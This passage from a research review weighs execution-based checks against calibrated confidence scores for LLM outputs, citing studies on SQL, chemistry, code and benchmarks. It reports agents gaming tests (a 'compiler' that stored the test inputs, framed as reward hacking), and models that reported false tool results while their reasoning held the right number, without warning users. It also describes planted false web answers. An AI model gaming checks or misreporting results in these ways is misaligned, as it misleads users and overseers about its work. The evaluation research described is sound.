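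Suppose *n*ₐ of the written solutions and *v*ₐ of the programs give some other answer, while *n*₀ and *v*₀ give the default. The system calculates

margin = ln[(*n*ₐ + 1)/(*n*₀ + 1)] + *λ* × ln[(*v*ₐ + 1)/(*v*₀ + 1)]

and switches to the other answer if the margin is above a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold of 0 and a weight *λ* of 4 on 500 training problems and kept them fixed afterwards. If 9 solutions and no programs support the default, while 1 solution and 7 programs support another answer, a simple vote keeps the default by 9 to 8. The formula gives ln(2/10) + 4 × ln(8), or about 6.7, so the system switches.

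Accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems rose from 31.8% to 86.9%. That comparison is very unfair, because the written solutions came from a model with half a billion parameters and the programs came from one with 7 billion. A better baseline, a majority vote among 16 programs from the same code model, scored 82.6%.

The remaining gain is 56 problems, and the full system still beats the baseline at the same token budget. The full system solved 1,146 problems, while the baseline solved 1,131 when it wrote 64 programs per problem. The full system used 44% fewer tokens than the baseline did in that comparison.

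But most of this gain came from better programs, not from combining words with programs. When Lu and colleagues took a simple majority vote among the programs their system had written, the vote solved 1,143 problems. So the better programs, which the system obtained with a different prompt, account for 53 of the 56 extra problems, and the formula for only 3. A net difference of 3 can't be significant in a paired test, since *p* would be 0.25 even if the formula solved 3 problems that the vote missed and missed none that the vote solved.

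The written solutions mattered more when they came from a better model. With 7-billion-parameter models producing both the written solutions and the programs, the system solved 1,169 problems (88.6%). The baseline solved 1,098 (83.2%) with the same number of calls (32) to a model of that size. The system's 16 programs alone solved 1,143, so the written solutions seem to have added about 26 problems, though that comparison doesn't use equal numbers of calls.

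Lu and colleagues also tested a version that could choose only among the 16 written answers. With the small language model, it solved 353 problems that the default got wrong and missed 3 that the default got right. This net gain of 350 is about 90% of the 390 additional problems that a perfect choice would have solved.

This kind of selection failed in İşcan's study, probably because the baseline was different. İşcan's baseline had already used execution to remove the obvious failures, so even a perfect selector could gain at most 17 tasks. Here, the written answers were untested until the programs ran, and a much stronger model wrote those programs.

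### Calculating in code

Some systems run code to produce the answer rather than to check it. Ran and colleagues had models answer their 436 environmental science problems in two ways, by working through the calculation in words and by writing a program that the system ran. For models that could write working programs, the two methods scored within about 3 points of each other.

Working in words took about 1.5 times as many tokens as code over a full run, so extra tokens don't explain the small gains from code. The output limit cut off the written answers to three problems, too few to change the overall score by even 1 point. The program that solved the longest problem, which had 11 parts, was under 40 lines.

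Code helped most when a calculation had to be repeated until the result stopped changing. In one kind of problem, the size of a particle depends on a correction factor that depends on the size. A program could carry out all the steps, but models working in words often substituted one value and stopped, or just stated that more steps were needed.

Models that program badly lost accuracy when they answered by writing code. Two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate science, got between 0.8% and 3.1% of answers right this way and did better when they reasoned in words. For most of the models, though, arithmetic was no longer the main source of error, so having a computer do it reduced token use more than it reduced mistakes.

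### When a gain remains

A check is most likely to improve accuracy on the same budget when it gives the system information that the baseline lacks. This can be a column definition, a program from a stronger model or, as with FALCON, a record of what the code does under attack. But if developers know in advance what information the model is missing, putting it in the prompt may use less of the budget.

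To benefit from a check, the system also needs a correct candidate to choose or a model that can write one. In the crash study, the basic system failed 17 of the 30 questions that compared two groups or periods, and none of the loops that gained accuracy fixed any of those 17. For cases like these, İşcan suggests methods that add new correct candidates, such as a stronger model or a search for relevant material.

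İşcan predicts that checks could help more in selecting a program when the baseline's visible tests are weaker, because wrong programs would then more often outnumber right ones among those that pass. The study didn't test this prediction.

### How far the results carry to stronger models

A stronger model makes fewer errors, so an experiment large enough to test a weaker model may be too small to test a stronger one. The 60 problems in Sethi's experiment might have been enough for a model that got a third of them wrong.

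İşcan's other explanations depend more on the model. A stronger model will probably find correct programs for many of the hard tasks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model couldn't solve, which would give selection and repair more chances to help. But it will also return a correct program more often on its first attempt. When İşcan let a somewhat stronger small model reason before answering, first-attempt accuracy rose, and the number of tasks on which tests could separate good candidates from bad ones fell from 5 to 1. Extra checks may therefore help most on tasks that a model solves sometimes but not reliably.

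The gain from better extraction should shrink as models get better at following instructions, but a newer or larger model doesn't always follow them better. In the crash study, one model with 1 billion parameters failed to produce a working query on 139 of the 300 questions, and the best model with 7 billion failed on 3. Yet Qwen-3.5, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, failed on 222, partly because it wrote its reasoning where the query should have been.

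The evidence about added checks in this section comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and from GPT-4o, which is now old. It gives good reason to doubt a reported gain if the baseline had fewer attempts, but it doesn't show that extra checks are useless for current frontier models, especially on large software projects. On the benchmark built from past vulnerabilities, most of Claude Fable 5's working programs were still insecure. A security test there would find far more problems than a second check of short exercises that the model already solves almost every time.

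## Does running the answer reveal errors better than a calibrated confidence score?

A system can decide which answers to withhold without running code or tools. It can prompt the model to rate its confidence, use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or sample several answers and see whether they match. The earlier example with 100 answers compared the check only with withholding answers at random, which almost any confidence score can beat. In this section, safety means how rarely a released answer is wrong.

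### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* if its values match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

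ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average score − share right|

If a model states 90% confidence in all of its answers and gets 70% right, its ECE is 0.20.

Anyone with some labelled answers can fix this. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to answers already marked right or wrong, and turns each raw score *s* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*)))

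The labelled answers must be separate from the ones used in the final test, because a score fitted to the test answers would look better than it is. For the overconfident model, the fitted score would be 0.70 for every answer. Its ECE would be close to zero, but it would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

Withholding needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and *AUROC* measures how well a score does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A check that only passes or fails answers also has an AUROC, which is the average of its detection rate and the share of right answers it passes. In the 100-answer example, that is (0.80 + 0.90)/2, or 0.85.

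Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged as long as its slope, *a*, is positive, because the answers stay ranked in the same order. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with temperature scaling, a similar method that adjusts all the scores by one formula. The scaling lowered a search agent's ECE from 0.528 to 0.500 and left its AUROC at 0.600.

### The same 100 answers with a confidence score

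Suppose we withhold the 31 answers with the lowest confidence scores, the same number we withheld using the check, and these include 18 of the 30 wrong answers.

| What selects the 31 withheld answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance | about 9 | about 48 | about 21 | 30% |
| Confidence score | 18 | 57 | 12 | 17.4% |
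| Check | 24 | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |

Running the answer lowers selective risk by 21.3 points compared with chance. The calibrated confidence score lowers it by 12.6 points without running anything, so running the answer improves on the score by 8.7 points.

This calculation works only because both methods have the same coverage. If a score were used to withhold just 10 answers, and all 10 were wrong, the selective risk would still be 20/90, or 22%.

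In the chemistry study of Polat and colleagues, the database check caught 92% of the wrong molecular formulas in stored answers, and 51% of the formulas it flagged were actually wrong. A judge model without tools caught 71%, and 86% of the formulas it flagged were wrong. If 22% of formulas are wrong, as in the main results, the check would withhold about 40% of the answers, and about 3% of the released answers would be wrong. The judge would withhold about 18%, and about 8% of the released answers would be wrong. The check is safer, but part of its advantage comes from releasing fewer answers.

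For formation energies, the methods without tools found more errors than the check did. The check caught 31% of the wrong values, the judge caught 53%, and a score that measured disagreement among eight samples caught 57%. About half of the values each method flagged were wrong.

### Database queries: agreement loses to judges

Queries are easy to compare once they have been run, because two queries that mean the same thing should return the same table. A system can therefore generate several queries for one question, run them all and use agreement among the results as a measure of confidence. Dave and colleagues recommend this method when users need high assurance and running the queries is feasible.

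*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) found that running the answer was a rather poor way to reveal errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 questions from BIRD, a benchmark with realistic databases. The system answered with the most common query, which was right 45.1% of the time. Richardson then tested how well various scores separated right queries from wrong ones.

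| Score | Uses execution? | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | Yes | 0.500 | n/a |
| Share of queries returning the same table | Yes | 0.613 | n/a |
| Probabilities the model gave its own query | No | 0.669 | n/a |
| Share of queries with identical text | No | 0.675 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o as judge | No | 0.770 | 0.319 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | No | 0.776 | 0.210 |
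| Both judges, fitted to held-out labels | No | 0.822 | 0.031 |

The judges read the question, the database's structure and the query, but not the query's result. They still did much better than agreement among executed queries. GPT-4o ranked queries well but had the worst calibration error in the table. Combining the two judges improved the ranking because they made different mistakes (the correlation between their scores was only 0.43).

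The difference mattered when the system had to withhold answers. Richardson chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The target was a selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) of 30%. Using the combined score, the system answered 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. No threshold on agreement in the queries' text met the target. The comparison slightly favours the judges, which needed extra model calls beyond the eight samples.

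Asking GPT-4o-mini to review its own query did not produce a usable confidence score. After one round of revision, it gave at least 90% confidence to 99% of its queries, but only 46.8% of them were right.

A score learned from labels can also work well only on the databases those labels came from. Richardson trained several verifiers on 6,400 labelled queries. Their AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but it fell to about 0.66 on new databases, below the 0.71 that GPT-4o achieved there without this training.

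### A second study with a fixed plan

Agreement did better in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, where Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a confidence score that their own company designed. The score combined agreement among five GPT-5.1 answers with checks such as whether the tables exist and whether numbers in the written answer appear in the query's results.

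On BIRD, the designed score had an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.721 for agreement alone, and it withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Its main fault was a rule that lowered confidence whenever the answer contained an unsupported remark, even one unrelated to the question.

Venkat and Anjali then wrote a simpler rule based on agreement plus a few checks. They finalized the rule and their predictions before generating any answers on a second benchmark, Spider. On 983 Spider answers, the new rule's AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.566 for the designed score (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.097 to 0.221). The new rule withheld 8.8% of right answers, while the designed score withheld 49.0%.

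That last comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the new rule also withheld fewer wrong answers (35.6%, compared with 54.8% for the designed score). If the designed score had also withheld 35.6% of the wrong answers, it would have withheld about 31.4% of the right ones. The new rule still withholds far fewer right answers, but the difference is 23 percentage points instead of 40.

The added checks did not clearly help. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.749 on Spider, though the difference from the new rule could be chance. The checks stopped the system from showing 166 answers without a warning, but 157 of them were right. The checks were more useful on a second run of BIRD, where 46 of the 264 affected answers were wrong and accuracy among the answers shown without a warning rose by 2.4 points.

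The checks also looked much better on artificial errors than on real ones. Four of them caught all 240 planted errors, such as a query on a nonexistent table. But GPT-5.1 seldom used nonexistent tables, and the designed score, which included these checks, withheld only 43.7% of its wrong answers on BIRD.

At reviewers' request, Venkat and Anjali added a judge that was not part of the fixed plan. They gave GPT-5.1 the question, the written answer, the queries and up to 20 rows of each result, and had it estimate the probability that the answer was right. The table compares this judge with Richardson's results.

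| | Richardson, BIRD | Venkat and Anjali, BIRD (second run) | Venkat and Anjali, Spider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement among executed queries | 0.613 | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| Model as judge | 0.770 to 0.776 | 0.689 | 0.805 |
| Judge combined with one other score | 0.822 (a second judge) | 0.769 (agreement) | 0.837 (agreement) |

The studies used different models and different definitions of a right answer. Richardson required the same table as the reference query, while Venkat and Anjali had a model grade the answers so that harmless differences in form did not count as errors. Under the stricter definition, Venkat and Anjali's judge scored lower than agreement in every test (on Spider, 0.605 compared with 0.639). The judge's lead on Spider is therefore uncertain, especially because the grader, the judge and the answering model all came from OpenAI.

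A query from another company's model was more dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once. Using its agreement with GPT-5.1 to break ties raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800, with a smaller gain under the stricter definition. In both studies, a second company's model added information that the first model did not provide.

### Why agreeing queries can all be wrong

Venkat and Anjali give the example of a user who asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows whose location column names that state. It runs without an error and returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state at the start of each site's code.

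A model that misunderstands what a database column means will probably make the same mistake in all five samples. The queries may be worded differently but return the same wrong table, so the samples agree completely. Drawing more samples would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Running a query tests what it does with the data, not whether the model has understood the column. A definition written by someone who maintains the database could reveal the mistake.

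This kind of mistake also happens on easier questions. In Richardson's results, agreement in the queries' text had an AUROC of 0.690 on queries with complex logic and 0.638 on simpler ones, where the model's samples often agreed on a wrong query. The GPT-4o judge scored 0.755 on the simpler queries because it could compare the query with the question.

Different queries can also return the same result by coincidence. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different Spider questions whose reference queries returned identical results on the databases supplied with the benchmark. If the same databases are also used to grade answers, agreement between queries seems a more reliable sign of correctness than it is. Liu and colleagues found this bias in all 16 combinations of score and model that they tested.

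### Confidence in generated programs

Ordinary confidence scores are a weak alternative to checking code by running it. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 scores on programs written by four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores included token probabilities, disagreement among samples and judges' verdicts. The best score for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696.

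In one example, a program had to compare every pair of elements in a list. A faulty version compared only neighbouring elements, but the model gave it about the same confidence as a correct version. Each token was a likely continuation of the text before it, and the fault appeared only in the behaviour of the whole program.

Fitting the confidence scores to labels made the probabilities more accurate, but the fitted scores predicted failures little better than the overall pass rate did. Withholding the least certain programs did not consistently raise accuracy among the rest. By contrast, İşcan's comparison of programs on extra inputs predicted hidden failures with a score of 0.798, but it used different models and covered only programs that had already passed the visible tests.

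A fair test should use the best available confidence score, which may not be an average over the whole program. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that low probabilities cluster on a few tokens and finer-grained scores separated right from wrong revisions far better than scores for the whole sequence. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that confidence was often high even in the least certain parts of failing programs, so finer-grained scores may not be enough on new programs.

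### The chemistry check as a confidence score

Polat and colleagues scored each answer by the share of its checked claims that passed their database check. On 958 answers, this score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. On average, the models stated 87% confidence and were right 83% of the time.

The check's score was closer to a true probability than the models' raw confidence was. The researchers never fitted that confidence to labels, so it is not a calibrated baseline. After they fitted the check's score to labels, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.060 on a separate set of 484 answers.

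ECE also can't show which score finds more errors, since a fixed score of 0.83 for every answer would have had an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is more informative here, and lower is better. In the separate set, 81% of the answers were right, so a constant prediction of 0.81 would have a Brier score of 0.81 × 0.19, or 0.154. The check's fitted score had a Brier score of 0.111, so it carried information about individual answers. To find out how much of that information was already in the models' stated confidence, the researchers would need to fit that confidence too and compare both scores at equal coverage.

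### Search and code change confidence in opposite directions

Tools can also change how confident a model is in its answer. Xuan and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three cases, so lower confidence is better.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
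|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. One proposed explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

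Code had a modest effect, and a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident. On AIME 2024, the model trained to use code had an ECE of 0.692 and an AUROC of 0.489, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the easier MATH-500 questions, its ECE was 0.151. The experiment used only one small model, and the last column of the table reflects extra training as well as the tool.

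Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. One reward cut ECE on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Another reward, which always scored a right answer above a wrong one, cut ECE only to 0.303, but accuracy was 45.5% and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

To use any of these scores, a developer has to choose a threshold below which the system withholds answers. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studies a standard way to choose it so that selective risk probably stays below a target. The method needs a set of labelled answers that had no role in building the score:

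1. Sort the labelled answers by score and pick some candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the answers above it and how many of them are wrong.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with those counts.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which that rate is within the target. If there is none, withhold everything.

The number of labels limits what this can achieve. If all the answers above a threshold are right, İşcan's formula for ruling out breakages also gives the number of labels needed, with *α* as the target error rate and *δ* as the permitted chance of failure. If a developer tries 20 thresholds and allows a 10% chance of failure overall, each threshold gets a *δ* of 0.005. A 10% target then requires at least 51 labelled answers above the threshold, all correct, and a 5% target requires 104. If 5% of the answers above the threshold are wrong,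 a 10% target requires about 195.

Balaji tested this on school mathematics with seven small open models and 67 to 158 labelled problems for each. The scores came from token probabilities and the models' internal states, not from running the answers. When the target was three-quarters of the model's usual error rate, the method found a threshold in only 10% of trials on average. A more efficient version raised that to 28%, but it released only 16% of answers on average, including trials in which it released none.

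The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a trial that finds no threshold counts as a success. If the method finds a threshold in 20% of trials, half of those thresholds could miss the target and the overall failure rate would be 10%. In one simulation, the method found a threshold in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target, usually by a small margin.

The method assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Balaji tested thresholds set on school mathematics on other subjects, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. The released answers were typically wrong almost as often as the model's answers overall.

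A threshold for an execution-grounded check could also fail on a different kind of answer. The chemistry check caught far more of the wrong formulas than of the wrong formation energies, so a threshold chosen on formulas would let through far too many wrong energies. Error rates also depend on who labels the answers as right or wrong. In work by Liu and colleagues, a system was designed to answer at most 10% of questions incorrectly, but two database experts judged that it answered 17 to 20% incorrectly.

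### Which checks repay their cost

A check that finds more errors than a confidence score may still use too much computation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe PriceCheck, which measures how often each check agrees with right answers and with wrong ones, and how many tokens it uses. The checks in their main experiment run no code. One solves the problem again and compares the answers. Another, the backward probe, writes reasoning that leads to the proposed answer and tests whether a model can recover the answer from that reasoning.

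| Check | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | New tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solving the problem again | 80.2% | 9.0% | 5,384 |
| Backward probe | 70.1% | 10.8% | 1,034 |
| Model's stated probability of being right | 72.5% | 54.5% | 0 |

The system can combine several runs, for example by releasing an answer once three new solutions agree with it and withholding it once three disagree. If the runs were independent, this rule would release about 94% of right answers and 0.6% of wrong ones. But the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the rule would probably release a larger share of wrong answers than that. PriceCheck therefore uses these estimates only to choose which rules to try, then tests those rules on labelled answers.

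Lee and colleagues' main experiment used 2,331 answers to competition mathematics problems, of which 99 were wrong. With a target of 1.5% selective risk, PriceCheck released 76.1% of answers on average and met the target in all 15 divisions of the data. When each method released the same share of answers, PriceCheck released 44 wrong answers over the 15 divisions, a judge released 60, and two scores based on the model's own confidence released 295 and 372.

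The token budgets were unequal, because solving a problem again takes thousands of tokens and computing the confidence scores generates none. A fairer comparison is with counting how many of three new solutions agreed, which used about as many tokens as PriceCheck. This count released fewer answers than PriceCheck at the same target and needed 16 solutions per answer to match it.

Running the check that needs less compute first can reduce the total compute. In one version, a small model's backward probe settled the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones went on to repeated solving. This used about a third as many tokens, weighted by model size, as repeated solving alone. The estimated saving in computing time was only about 30%, because the small model ran slower than expected for its size.

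## When does a passed or failed check mislead?

In the 100-answer example, the check passes 6 wrong answers and flags 7 right ones. Four faults can cause mistakes like these, and they don't all do the same damage. As before, safety means how rarely a released answer is wrong.

| Fault | Example | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs but answers the wrong question | A statistics program estimates the wrong effect | Accuracy, and also safety if the system treats running as passing |
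| The tool returns a false result | A calculator's output is 20% too high | Accuracy and safety |
| The tests cover too little | A database handles each command alone but fails when a query combines them | Safety, and also accuracy if the system stops working once the tests pass |
| The reference is wrong | A test requires a function name that the task never mentions | Only the measurement, unless the system uses the reference while it works |

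### Programs that run but answer the wrong question

A program can run without an error and still give a wrong answer. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CAUSALVERIFY* on causal analysis, which uses data to estimate the effect of one thing on another. They gave seven models 100 artificial datasets, each with a research question, and had them write programs to estimate the effect. They counted a model's estimate as correct if it was within 50% of the estimate from a reference program that analysed the same data.

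Of the 700 attempts, 426 produced a program that ran, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed the comparison. In 40 cases the estimate was too far off, and in the other 26 the output contained no usable estimate. Few of the failures were near misses, since doubling the tolerance lowered the failure rate only to 14.1%.

How strongly a successful run indicates a right answer depends on the model, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to any one of them. Only 10 of the 45 Kimi programs that ran were right, and the other 35 account for more than half of the 66 failures. Without Kimi, the failure rate drops to about 8%. Claude Sonnet's programs were right 98.0% of the time when they ran.

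Comparing models' answers does not always reveal an error, because the models can make the same mistake. In an earlier trial, models from two companies both returned an estimate of 5.075 instead of 1.428 because their programs ran a standard statistical routine on a truncated range of the data. The written conclusions also did little to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. By a simple keyword count, the text gave the true direction of the effect for 67.8% of the correct programs and 60.0% of the incorrect ones.

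Many of the errors come from the plan rather than the code. In another experiment, nine models read descriptions of published studies, chose a plan of analysis and carried it out on artificial data built to match the studies. The estimate and its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) both matched the reference in 15.0% of attempts, and in 51.5% when the models used the reference plan instead of their own. But the reference plan also set conventions, such as how to calculate the standard error, and a model could reasonably have chosen different ones, so some of the original mismatches may not have been mistakes.

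### Tools that return false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code executor to run their programs. Each program ran normally, but before the model saw the result, software multiplied or divided the numbers in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems, it also reversed the sign.

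The *adoption rate* is the share of problems on which a model gave the false number as its answer. The *override rate* is the same share among problems the model had answered correctly without the tool. The last column covers a second version of the experiment, with factors between about 2 and 101.

| Model | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Adoption rate, larger errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
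| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 34.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

Four of the models in the table solved about 93% of the problems unaided, yet their adoption rates range from 4.9% to 60.4%. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't determine whether a model will reject a wrong result. Adopting a wrong result harms both accuracy and safety, because the model replaces an answer it could have got right with a wrong one that it presents as right.

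The models often made extra tool calls when a tool's output was false, so they may have detected a problem. Some wrote the right number in their reasoning but reported the false one, and they rarely warned the user. They were much more likely to adopt a false output when it came from a tool call than when the user supplied it.

Telling the models to verify tool results lowered average adoption for the code executor and for the study's two other tools, web search and a second model that summarized documents. Accuracy with working tools stayed about the same. A similar prompt had almost no effect in the SilentGuard experiment, probably because a model can redo a sum by itself but could not count those records without the faulty interface.

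Whether a check catches a fault also depends on the test. A fault that multiplies every number by the same factor leaves sums consistent, so a sum test like SilentGuard's would miss it. SilentGuard missed some new faults for the same reason. A calculation with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, would expose the multiplication fault.

Real code executors rarely get arithmetic wrong, so these figures measure how much models trust the tool, not how often it fails. False search results are a more realistic danger. When Yang and colleagues planted plausible false answers in web pages, the 14 models they tested adopted them 68.0% of the time on average. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted them about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

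### Tests that cover too little

A set of tests can all be correct and still leave most of a program's behaviour unchecked. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests cover each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables and group rows, while a hidden test sends a query that does both. The specification states that users will combine features, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

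The researchers report the gap between the two scores:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the method used to search for better versions. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size was only a rough predictor. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

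In an extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table instead of compiling anything. Other agents wrote features that each worked alone but did not share data.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. That label is probably too strong, because some gap would appear without any gaming. If 95% of features work and failures are independent, a test that combines three features passes about 86% of the time (0.95³), a gap of 9 points. Independent failures can't explain gaps of 40 points or more in programs that pass nearly all the visible tests, but even those gaps may arise because an agent failed to design a program whose parts fit together.

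Safety suffers if a developer releases every program that passes the visible tests, because those programs can still be faulty. Accuracy also suffers if the system stops once the tests pass, because the agent gets no signal that errors remain.

### Why optimising against a check weakens a pass

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. Correct programs always pass the tests, and wrong programs pass 10% of the time. With one attempt per task, 50 correct programs and about 5 wrong ones pass, so about 91% of the passing programs are correct.

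Now suppose the same model draws up to 20 programs per task, and the system returns the first that passes the same tests. On a task the model can't solve, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong programs passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, if the attempts are independent. About 44 wrong programs now pass along with the 50 right ones. Accuracy is still 50%, but selective risk, the share of passing programs that are wrong, rises from 9% to 47%.

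Real attempts are not independent, and extra attempts raise accuracy on tasks the model can sometimes solve. But an agent that reads the failure messages can tailor its output to the tests, which may produce more false passes than random retries would.

The SpecBench results are consistent with this. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and for some agents the largest gaps grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none had a gap of zero.

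### References that are wrong

If researchers use a faulty reference only to grade answers, the score is wrong but the answers are unaffected. A working program that fails a faulty test, for example, still works. The reference does more damage when a system uses it to repair answers, as it would have with the chemistry database's band gaps, or to decide which answers to release.

Liu and colleagues studied the effect on decisions about whether to release an answer. Four models each wrote 50 SQL queries for each of 508 questions. The system answered with the most common result if enough of the 50 queries produced it, and the researchers used labelled answers to set that threshold. They labelled the answers by running each query on the one database supplied with the benchmark and comparing the resulting table with the one from a reference query.

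The researchers then relabelled the same released answers using several databases per question, which makes two different queries less likely to return the same result by coincidence. Measured risk, the share of all questions answered incorrectly, rose by between 2.73 and 10.23 points.

The stricter labels also had faults. Two SQL experts judged answers from two of the models without seeing either set of labels. They judged 15 to 18% of the answers marked correct by the stricter labels to be wrong, but only 36 to 37% of those marked incorrect, so most of the rejections were false alarms. One cause was that an estimated 17.5% of the benchmark's questions had a defective reference query. This system also uses the labels to set its threshold, so faulty labels can harm safety as well as the measurement. That is how a 10% target turned into the 17 to 20% mentioned earlier.

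Tests for software can be wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits part of a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description left out.

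One task was to make a program read Python's type annotations when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage represents 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

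OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The best models scored 80.3%, so at least roughly 10 points must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

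### Hidden tests and independent checkers

Hidden tests are usually used to catch agents that fit their solutions to the visible tests, and SpecBench shows that they work for this purpose. But hiding a test doesn't help if the test expects the wrong result. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were hidden from the models and still rejected correct solutions.

A passed test can also mislead if the model has already seen the fix. The SWE-bench problems come from public projects, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. A pass on a faulty test can therefore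 be a sign that the model remembers the fix.

A second, independent checker can reveal faults in the first. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, investigator agents that could run the code flagged 200 tasks as broken, while teams of five engineers, working in parallel, flagged 249. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If OpenAI had relied on the agents alone, it would have undercounted the tasks where passing the tests is weak evidence that the code is correct.

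When two checkers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the SQL study, each set of labels matched the experts on only 74 to 80% of the answers the experts agreed on.

### Formal proofs

A test covers one input, while a formal proof can cover every input within stated limits. Someone states the required behaviour mathematically, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

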